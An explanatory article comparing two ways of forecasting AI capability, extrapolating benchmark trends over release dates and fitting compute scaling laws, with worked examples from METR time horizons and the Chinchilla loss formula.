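# Forecasting AI Capability from Time Trends or from Scaling Laws

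## Two ways to forecast what AI will be able to do

Forecasts of AI capability are estimates of how well AI systems will perform particular tasks in the future. Most forecasts based on measurements use one of two methods. In a time regression, the forecaster plots the scores of past models against their release dates, fits a curve and extends it. With a scaling law, the forecaster fits a formula, usually a power law, that relates a model's performance to its training inputs, chiefly the amount of computation. The forecaster then applies the formula to estimates of the inputs future models will get.

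A time regression needs only a starting value, a growth rate and a date. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, predicted how long a software task the best AI model would be able to complete by the end of the year. The best model METR had measured at that point, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a human engineer about five hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this length had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and that the same pace would bring it to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that growth had recently sped up, so her median guess was 24 hours.

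A scaling-law forecast needs more inputs: a rule relating task length to computation, and an estimate of the computation behind the best model of late 2026. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) proposes that the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of training computation. The paper derives this rule from a model in which spending on computation also drives better algorithms, and it describes the experimental support as limited. If computation keeps growing at its old pace, the forecast is the same as the trend's, a little under 20 hours. If its growth rate halves, task length doubles once instead of twice, and the forecast drops to about 10 hours.

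Cotra's forecast looked too low within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its measured time horizon was about 12 hours, compared with the six to seven hours expected at the old pace. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, however, so this one result does not rule out the old pace. METR has few tasks that long, and in its January update METR (2026) had timed human experts on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, using estimates for the rest. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

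### Terms and scales

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), used to train a model. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that the largest models passed 10²⁴ FLOP around 2023, which is roughly what a human brain performs in its first thirty years. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods that language models largely drafted and researchers then checked.

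Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Its size is much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a regression to estimate a gain of about twentyfold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 40, but warns that better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. Forecasters often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. For example, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as a baseline has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

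While a language model trains, it repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the loss is its average error. In the usual units, a loss of 2 means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of about 14%, taking the geometric mean, and a loss of 1.9 means about 15%. People outside a laboratory mostly care about downstream performance, the model's scores on useful or interesting tasks, rather than such small differences in loss. Researchers measure downstream performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. According to Sarma and colleagues, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, rose from about 44% for GPT-3 in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024.

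Once every good model scores near 100% on a benchmark, it no longer tells them apart, so a forecaster who wants one long data series needs a measure that outlasts any single test. Two such measures come up often in this subject. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. At an 80% success rate, the horizons are four to six times shorter. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single score estimated from results on many benchmarks. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places GPT-4, from March 2023, at 125.8 and o1, from December 2024, at 142.3.

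A frontier model is one that scored higher than every model released before it. Kwa and colleagues measured 12 from 2019 to 2025, so a time regression on frontier models may have only a dozen data points.

### What the forecaster wants to know

The choice of forecasting method depends partly on why someone wants the forecast. An employer or a regulator mostly wants to know what the best public model will do by a certain date. Release dates suit this question well, though not perfectly. Kwa and colleagues date a model by its first public announcement, and METR's page of new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that METR may skip some releases. The best model is also sometimes unreleased. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that when METR examined Anthropic's internal research in the autumn of 2026, it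 found three unreleased models whose training runs had ended between July and October.

A laboratory about to pay for a large training run knows the compute, data and method it plans to use, and wants to forecast what that particular model will be able to do. The release date is of little help, because a regression on time gives the same forecast for any two models released on the same day, even if one was trained with a hundred times as much compute as the other.

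Forecasters can also ask what would happen if the inputs changed, for example because investors lost patience or a government restricted chip sales. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have made too little use of forecasts partly because they can't learn the effect of their own choices from a bare probability. They recommend asking how a projected capability would shift under different investment or diplomatic scenarios.

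A conditional forecast gives performance for a stated path of inputs, without claiming that the inputs will follow that path. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if compute grows as OpenAI has projected, AI systems will reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. An unconditional forecast predicts performance without stating such a condition. Kwa and colleagues extend their trend line and get a 50% time horizon of one month (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031, without specifying how compute will grow.

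A scaling law by itself yields only forecasts that are conditional on its inputs. To get a date from it, a forecaster must also predict those inputs, and any error in that prediction carries over into the date. Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), goes about as far as anyone has in predicting them. In the model, investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates work, automation raises output, and part of the output is reinvested in AI, so the inputs are calculated within the model. This requires many simplifications. For instance, *GATE* leaves out the supply and quality of data and reduces algorithmic progress to one number.

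A time regression assumes that whatever drove scores up in the past will keep growing in much the same way. Forecasters seldom state this condition, and the regression looks unconditional because it gives a date directly.

The distinction matters when someone checks the forecast. An unconditional forecast that misses was wrong, but a conditional forecast can miss either because the formula was wrong or because the inputs differed from what was assumed. The fair test of a conditional forecast is to put the true inputs into the formula and see what it would have predicted, which requires knowing those inputs.

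### What a date stands for

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses release dates to forecast, but concedes that there is no inherent reason for a date to influence performance. It speculates that the date works as an aggregate of other inputs. A frontier model released this month reflects the compute its developers could buy this year and the algorithmic improvements they had found by then. By extension, the date may also reflect inputs that no outsider could list.

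A compute figure leaves a lot out. In that same paper, it covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It omits the later training that shapes the model's behaviour and the computation the model uses while it answers. On past data, release date also predicted capability about as well as compute did. The researchers predicted two general measures of capability from compute and, separately, from release date, and a straight line accounted for more than 91% of the variance in every case. This is a weak test, since almost any two quantities that both climb steadily will fit each other, but it does show that using the date instead of compute lost little accuracy.

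Anthropic's recent record is a better argument for this side. METR's report on the company, as summarized by The Indian Express, estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on its own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributes most of the speed-up, as of October 2026, to AI's help to Anthropic's researchers. A forecaster who knew Anthropic's training compute exactly but used an old estimate of algorithmic progress would have missed the speed-up. So would a forecaster who extended a line through the scores up to October 2025, but refitting that line with each new score would have raised the forecast without anyone having to identify the cause first.

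Critics of time trends also accept that dates cause nothing, but they conclude that a trend lasts only as long as its causes do, and a time regression includes none of those causes. One cause is compute, which requires money, chips and electricity. If a forecaster has good reason to think that spending will level off in 2028, a time regression has no place to enter that belief, and more data on scores and dates won't reveal when the trend will bend. Whitfill and colleagues point out that time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Because compute growth never slowed in that period, the record alone can't show what the horizon would do with less compute. Estimating that requires a theory, and the estimate is only as reliable as the theory.

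Erdil objects to extrapolation for a different reason. He agrees that it is often the more reliable method for tasks AI systems can already do with some minimal competence, but he thinks it is close to useless for tasks they cannot do at all. A straight line through near-zero scores on robotics or remote office work might put success decades or centuries away, but benchmark scores do not rise in straight lines. He mentions a 2016 table of what people then considered the important capabilities of AI, which omits programming, mathematics and question answering. He would reason instead from the resources a human brain needs, and on assumptions he calls conservative, he estimates at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. His objection seems to apply to some scaling laws as well, because a formula fitted to benchmark scores also needs scores that have risen above near zero.

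A forecast can fail because nobody measured an important input or because a measured input, such as compute, departs from its trend. The two sides disagree more about which of these failures to worry about than about what causes progress. Which matters more probably depends on how far ahead one looks. Over the next six months, a sharp break in compute growth is unlikely because developers have already bought or ordered much of what they will use, so surprises will tend to come from methods. A break is more likely over ten years. Fivefold annual growth for a decade would multiply today's compute by about ten million, and a forecaster who extends a trend that far is assuming something like that growth, whether or not compute appears in the equation.

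### How both methods came into use

People used computing power to forecast AI capability before scaling laws were discovered. Erdil recalls that in 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁶ operations per second, extended Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Such forecasts were not based on a measured relationship between how much computation a machine uses and how well it performs.

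In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented that the performance of language models improves as a power law in compute, data and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised the law in 2022 and worked out how best to split a compute budget between a larger model and more text. Compute-based forecasts became more common as these results appeared, and Sarma and colleagues trace several of them. Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need, and gave a median date of about 2050. Two years later she moved the median to about 2040 because compute and algorithms had both advanced faster than she had assumed. In 2023, Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" instead used scaling laws to derive an upper bound on the necessary compute. As of early 2026,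 its median was around 2033.

Forecasting from scaling laws depends on knowing how much compute models use, and laboratories became less willing to disclose this. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave no figure for training compute. Sarma and colleagues describe key inputs as often proprietary or difficult to verify. Release dates remained public, as did access to most models.

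In METR's March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues gave models 170 tasks, most of which they had also timed skilled humans doing. They computed a time horizon for each model and regressed the logarithm of that horizon on the model's release date. The horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about every seven months. Other researchers had fitted capability to dates before, but secrecy about compute probably helped this version spread. The unit surely helped too, because people can understand hours of human work without knowing what a loss is. METR has kept the series going, with a larger set of tasks from January 2026.

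Developers may be starting to disclose a little more. In late November 2026, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pre-training (*e* raised to the power of the loss) had improved over time. It asked other developers to do the same and proposed the figure as a measure for pacing AI development. Outsiders can extrapolate such a series by date, but to fit a scaling law to it they would also need to know the compute used for each point.

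## How a forecast from release dates is made

A time regression is easy to fit, but the forecaster must first decide which models to count and what scale to plot their scores on. These decisions can change the forecast by months or years.

### From scores to a line

The forecaster first needs one number per AI model, such as METR's time horizon or the ECI. Each measure comes from its own statistical model, so every point on the chart has some error before anyone fits a trend line.

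Developers also release small, cheap models, which are of little use for predicting what the best AI will do next year. Most forecasters therefore use only frontier models. A regression on all releases would follow the average release, which scores lower and may improve at a different pace.

Forecasters also need to put the scores on a scale where steady progress makes a straight line. Time horizons have grown exponentially, so forecasters take their logarithm. In base 2, one unit is one doubling, so 60 minutes becomes 5.9 and 120 minutes becomes 6.9. Percentages need a different scale because they can't exceed 100. If the best score was 70% last year and is 90% now, a straight line gives 110% next year. The logit of a score *p*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), stretches the scale near both ends, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. A straight line through the logits of 70% and 90% gives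 97% next year.

Write *y* for the transformed score and *t* for the release date. The line is

*y* = *a* + *b*·*t*

and ordinary least squares chooses the *a* and *b* that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. The slope works out as

*b* = Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²

where *t̄* and *ȳ* are the averages over the models. If *y* is a base-2 logarithm and *t* is in days, the doubling time is 1/*b* days. Kwa and colleagues report that METR's trend, fitted this way, is not sensitive to giving some models more weight than others, or to using estimated training dates in place of release dates.

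For a forecast, one puts a future date *t\** into the equation and undoes the transformation. The textbook prediction interval around the forecast *ŷ* is

*ŷ* ± *q*·*s*·√(1 + 1/*n* + (*t\** − *t̄*)² / Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²)

Here *n* is the number of models, and *s* is the typical distance of a model from the line. The multiplier *q* comes from Student's *t* distribution. For a 95% interval, it is about 2 with many models and 3.2 with five. Under the square root, the 1 allows for the new model's own distance from the line, 1/*n* for error in the line's height, and the remaining term for error in its slope. Only the slope term grows as the forecast reaches further ahead.

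### From a date to a benchmark score

Often the question is about one particular benchmark, which may be too new to have a history. The forecaster can then go through a general measure of capability, *z*, in two steps:

*z* = *c*·*t* + *d*

score = σ(*g*·*z* + *k*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*))

The sigmoid function σ is the inverse of the logit and turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fit the line only to frontier models, because they want to forecast the frontier. They fit the sigmoid to all models, because they expect the relation between general capability and benchmark score to be the same for weak and strong models. The sigmoid is therefore fitted to many more points than the line.

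*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places GPT-5 at 2.65 on its capability scale and estimates that the frontier has risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. On a hypothetical benchmark where a model of capability 3.2 would score 50% and the sigmoid slope is 2, GPT-5 would score about 25%. The best model would score 50% a year later, 75% after two years and 90% after three. Capability rises at a constant rate in this forecast, but the score gains 25 points in each of the first two years and 15 in the third. With growth rates at the two ends of the confidence interval, the two-year forecast ranges from 67% to 83%.

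A sigmoid is hard to fit while every model still scores near zero, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, as the paper acknowledges.

Pimpale and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, as their general measure of capability. From these they forecast results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. For January 2026, they forecast scores of 54% for agents with a simple set of tools and 87% for agents with the best published set-ups. Both forecasts use the same release dates and ratings, so the 33-point gap comes from which past scores the researchers included in the fit.

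### Five models from METR's table

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes a table of re-estimated horizons, and five of its record-setters are enough to work an example by hand.

| Model | Announced | 50% time horizon (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
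| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

Least squares on the base-2 logarithms gives a slope of 0.00662 doublings a day, or one doubling every 151 days. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. The line gives 424 minutes for that date, about 7 hours, with a 95% prediction interval from 2.8 to 18 hours. Leaving out GPT-4 shortens the doubling time to 120 days and raises the forecast to about 9 hours. The interval then runs from 1.9 to 42 hours, because four models released over nine months are too few to estimate the slope precisely.

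METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes. Both forecasts were too low, though both intervals contain the result.

The comparison is inexact because METR corrected its method in March 2026, removing a statistical penalty it had been applying by mistake. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The figure of 11 hours 59 minutes includes the correction, but the five values in the January table predate it. It is fairer to compare them with the figure first reported for Opus 4.6, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives as about 14.5 hours. Against that figure, the five-model forecast was off by a factor of two.

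Other reasonable choices would reduce the forecast's error. When METR dropped the tasks whose text is public, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly the five-model line's forecast, while most other models' estimates changed by only 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well, and METR suspects this shows how much a handful of tasks can affect an estimate.

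### Early points and narrow records

GPT-4 changes the doubling time so much because it stands alone. The other four models came out within nine months of each other, almost two years after it. Statisticians measure this kind of influence with a quantity called leverage, which for model *i* is

1/*n* + (*tᵢ* − *t̄*)² / Σ(*tⱼ* − *t̄*)²

GPT-4's leverage is 0.94, which means that if METR had measured its horizon as twice as long, the line at March 2023 would have risen by 94% of a doubling. The line therefore passes close to GPT-4 whatever horizon METR measured for it. The leverage of o3 is 0.22. Moving GPT-4 from the bottom of its 95% interval to the top changes the doubling time from 127 days to 181, while doing the same with o3 changes it from 154 days to 148.

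The forecast for February 2026 is less sensitive. It moves only from 8.5 to 6 hours as GPT-4's estimate varies across its interval, because the four later models largely determine the line's position near that date. Distant forecasts depend much more on the slope. The line through all five models reaches one month of human work (167 hours) in late December 2027, while the line without GPT-4 reaches it in late June 2027.

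An old data point can determine a long-range forecast, and old data points are often the least comparable. Kwa and colleagues had to build a set of tasks that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds to measure models from before 2023 at all. They wanted those older models because fits to shorter periods were unstable. A fit to models from 2023 onwards gave a doubling time of about six months, and a fit to 2024 models alone gave about three months.

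The example also leaves out some record-setters. METR's fit to models released since the start of 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days. Part of the difference comes from 2024 models such as GPT-4o, which METR estimated at about 5 minutes on the new tasks, while the five-model line gives 23 minutes for the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. Leaving these models out of the table makes progress look smoother than it was.

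Keeping only record-setters causes problems when measurements are noisy. METR's January table has a second version of GPT-4, from November 2023, with a horizon of 3.6 minutes. That is six seconds longer than the March version's horizon, so under a strict rule it counts as a frontier model. Adding it to the five cuts the doubling time from 151 days to 137 and raises the forecast for February 2026 to 7.4 hours. Yet the two versions' intervals are nearly identical, so the measurements barely show which was better. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that even GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart, have heavily overlapping intervals, although the newer model is obviously more capable.

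Selecting only record-setting models also favours measurements that err upward. Suppose two equally capable models come out a month apart. The later one enters the regression as a new record if its measurement errs upward, and drops out if it errs downward. The remaining records are somewhat too high on average, which raises the whole line. An early overestimate can also keep several accurate measurements out of the data, and with a dozen points that can change the slope as well. One remedy is to redraw the data many times with random errors, reselect the records each time and look at the spread of slopes.

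METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. If METR skips a record-setter, the next one it measures is compared with an older model, so the jump looks larger.

### Why the usual interval is too narrow

The prediction interval in the METR example was wide because it was based on only five models, and it contained the result. For forecasts further ahead, the same formula tends to give intervals that are too narrow, because it assumes that each model's distance from the line is independent of the others and that the true trend is a straight line on the chosen scale.

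Kwa and colleagues point out that errors in the time horizons are highly correlated because all models attempt the same tasks. If the tasks of a given length happen to be easy for AI, every model's estimated horizon will be too long. This error raises the whole line but mostly leaves its slope unchanged, so they trust the slope more than any single model's horizon. But a forecast of when AI will reach one-month tasks also depends on the line's height. If the tasks don't represent ordinary office work, the whole line could be in the wrong place for a forecaster who cares about that work, and the scatter around the line would not reveal the error.

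Progress itself can also produce correlated errors. A new training method that lifts one model above the trend will probably lift its successors too, since developers keep what works and copy each other. A regression treats each of those models as independent evidence, even though their gains may all come from one discovery. Twelve frontier models may then provide only as much information as five or six independent observations.

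The interval that forecasters publish with a trend may not be a prediction interval. Kwa and colleagues give a doubling time of 207 days, with a range of 166 to 240 that they got by redrawing the tasks and attempts at random 10,000 times and refitting the line. That range shows how much the slope depends on the choice of tasks, but doesn't account for how far the next model might fall from the line. Their 80% interval for when models will be able to do one-month tasks was about two years wide. They wrote that the analysis left out future changes in the trend and the gap between their tasks and real work, which account for most of their uncertainty. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

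Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential curve because it fits well, with an *R*² of at least 0.96, and needs only two parameters. Linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. They decided against more flexible curves because 12 models were too few to estimate the extra parameters. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because the data don't show where it would start to level off.

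*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is a reanalysis that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that saturates. All four predict the task results about equally well, with almost identical calibration. But their forecasts differ greatly, and the saturating curve almost never reaches month-long tasks. A commenter objected that the alternatives would probably fit badly on models from before 2023. The author refitted all four to the full record, and their scores were still close.

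METR's case for simplicity is a good reason to use an exponential for the central forecast, but the interval around it should also account for the other curve shapes, which the standard formula leaves out. Giving the saturating curve even a 10% chance should add a long tail of late dates, and giving the quadratic the same chance should add some early ones.

### Starting from the latest model

The technology-forecasting literature offers a different way to draw a trend and its interval. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the falling cost of a technology as a random walk with drift and tested the idea on 53 technologies. Let *y* be the logarithm of the cost. The usual regression assumes

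*yₜ* = *y₀* + *μt* + *eₜ*

where *μ* is the rate of change and *eₜ* is noise that affects only year *t*. The random walk assumes

*yₜ* = *yₜ₋₁* + *μ* + *nₜ*

so each year starts from wherever the last one ended, and a surprise *nₜ* stays in the series for good.

The two assumptions lead to different forecasts after a surprising result. Claude Opus 4.6, at its corrected figure, was about three-quarters of a doubling above the five-model line. A forecaster who assumes the regression expects the next models to fall back towards the line, while one who assumes the random walk expects the lead to last and starts the next forecast from Opus 4.6.

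To forecast *τ* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add *τ* times the estimated drift. The drift is the average yearly change over the last *m* years, and the changes in between cancel:

*μ̂* = (*yₜ* − *yₜ₋ₘ*)/*m*

The doubling time depends only on the first and last observations. In the METR example those are GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which are 6.5 doublings and 986 days apart, so the doubling time is again 151 days. Starting from Opus 4.5, the forecast for 5 February 2026 is about seven and a half hours.

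The forecast can go wrong because the drift estimate is off and because new surprises accumulate. If the yearly surprises have variance *K*², the estimated drift has variance *K*²/*m*, and projecting it *τ* years ahead multiplies that by *τ*². The new surprises add *τK*². Together they make the expected squared error

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

*K* is also estimated from the data, which multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated *K*², by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). With 16 years of data, the typical error is 1.1 times the estimated *K* after one year, 2.4 times after four and 6.1 times after sixteen. A perfect estimate of the drift would remove the *τ*² term, but the error would still grow with the square root of time. Under the regression's assumptions, by contrast, someone who knew the line exactly would be as certain about 2040 as about next year.

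Farmer and Lafond tested this on past cost data for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. For every possible year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in total. The errors grew the further ahead they forecast, much as the formula requires. On average, the random walk forecast better than a regression on time, especially over short periods. Errors also kept falling as they used longer histories, up to *m* = 16. This favours fitting a trend to the longest available record, as long as the underlying rate has not changed.

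The simple random walk still understated the errors. The squared errors were about twice as large as it implied. To match them, Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's surprise carry over into the next, using

*yₜ* − *yₜ₋₁* = *μ* + *vₜ* + *θvₜ₋₁*

with *θ* = 0.63, so that a good year tends to come before another good year. When they averaged estimates of *θ* from the individual series, they got only 0.25, and they admit that they cannot tell whether their model is correctly specified. In passing they cite earlier studies which found that intervals based on a model's fit to past data come out too tight.

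The test makes trend forecasting look better than it is in one respect. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost rose, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop.

The simple random walk, applied to the five METR models and adjusted for the uneven gaps between them, gives a 95% interval of 2.5 to 23 hours for 5 February 2026. The regression's interval was 2.8 to 18 hours, so the choice of method makes little difference over ten weeks. For a date one year after Opus 4.5's release, however, the regression gives 9 to 79 hours and the random walk gives 1.7 to about 470 hours.

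The random walk is surely too pessimistic here. A record cannot fall, so the best horizon will not drop to 1.7 hours when Opus 4.5 already has more than five. Over 90% of the estimated variance comes from one jump, the doubling between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 in seven weeks. Much of that jump could be measurement error, which does not accumulate from model to model. A realistic interval probably lies between the two. Five data points are too few to place it, because that requires separating noise in the tests from real surprises in progress.

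Results about the cost of chemicals are also weak evidence about the abilities of AI. Of the 53 technologies, DNA sequencing improved fastest. Its cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, whereas METR's time horizon has grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year since 2019. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger yearly surprises. If the pattern extends to AI, its yearly surprises should be larger than those of almost any technology in their data.

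## How a forecast from scaling laws is made

A laboratory first trains dozens or hundreds of small models, fits a formula to their losses and uses it to predict the loss of a much larger model. The forecaster then has to estimate when someone will train that larger model, how much training methods will have improved by then, and how the lower loss will affect performance on useful tasks.

### The loss formula

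The most widely used formula comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They modelled the final loss as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

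*E* is the loss that would remain however large the model was and however much text it trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. Many words could follow "She opened the", so even a perfect predictor would often be wrong. *A*/*N*ᵅ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and *B*/*D*ᵝ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters cuts *A*/*N*ᵅ by about a fifth.

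Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Compute is therefore *C* ≈ 6*ND*, and a laboratory with a fixed budget has to choose between a large model trained on little text and a small model trained on a lot. The *N* that minimises *L* for a given *C* is proportional to *C* raised to the power β/(α + β). When α and β are nearly equal, that power is close to ½, so parameters and tokens should both grow with the square root of compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to *C* raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), so the ratio stays almost constant when α and β are nearly equal.

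DeepMind tested this advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 points higher. The result supports the advice about how to divide a budget, but it is weaker evidence that the formula accurately predicts the loss of large models.

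The constants in the 2022 paper turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in one of its charts and fitted the formula again. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. DeepMind's constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected formula agrees with the 20:

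*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/*D*⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

### A tenfold increase in compute

Suppose a developer has ten times the compute used to train Chinchilla. The exponents for parameters and tokens are nearly equal, so the best plan is to multiply both quantities by roughly √10, or 3.16.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
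| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss, *E* | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9739 | 1.9211 |

The two penalties together shrink by a third, but the total loss falls by only 2.7%. The typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. With the rounded constants from the 2022 paper, the predicted loss would fall from 1.94 to 1.86, a drop more than a third larger.

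The example also extrapolates far beyond DeepMind's experiments. The largest of their nine fixed compute budgets was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about two thousand times smaller than the run in the right-hand column. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula describes DeepMind's data well when fitted to all of it, but that when fitted only to small runs, it predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens.

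In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) measured errors of this kind at Meta. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to about 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the results of three runs that used about ten times as much compute. The predictions were off by 5.2% on average, roughly twice the improvement that the Chinchilla example predicts from a tenfold increase in compute. On a second collection of models, the error in the most distant predictions was 2.5%.

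They attribute much of the error to the formula's assumption that parameters and text affect the loss independently. In their data, increasing both lowered the loss by more than the separate effects combined. Raising the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power *k* allows for this, and it cut the error on the three large runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the second collection, it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%.

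According to Videau and colleagues, leading laboratories mostly avoid the problem by keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and fitting loss to compute alone. This works for a developer who plans to keep the same ratio, but it can't predict the loss of a model trained on far more text than usual for its size.

### From loss to a capability forecast

The loss formula doesn't give a date or a test score. The date depends on how fast compute grows. If leading developers keep increasing training compute four- to sixfold each year, a run with ten times the compute comes 15 to 20 months later. Anyone can estimate past compute as 6*ND* when a developer publishes *N* and *D*, but future compute is always a guess.

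Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, even for the past. The fitted constants apply to one architecture, one training method and one kind of text. For instance, Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study in which better data lowered the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Forecasters usually keep the old constants and put effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, into the formula. If methods became three times as efficient by the time of the tenfold run, they would enter thirty times Chinchilla's compute, and the predicted loss would be 1.90 instead of 1.92. Any figure for future gains assumes that researchers will keep finding improvements at some chosen rate.

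Finally, the forecaster has to convert loss into scores on useful tasks. Researchers can measure both loss and scores for existing models, so this relationship is better supported by evidence than any projection of compute or algorithms. But the forecaster has to apply it to losses that no model has yet reached, which means assuming that the fitted curve continues.

### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results

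OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful forecast. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. It made the prediction by fitting the curve *L* = *aCᵇ* + *c* to models trained in the same way with up to 10,000 times less compute.

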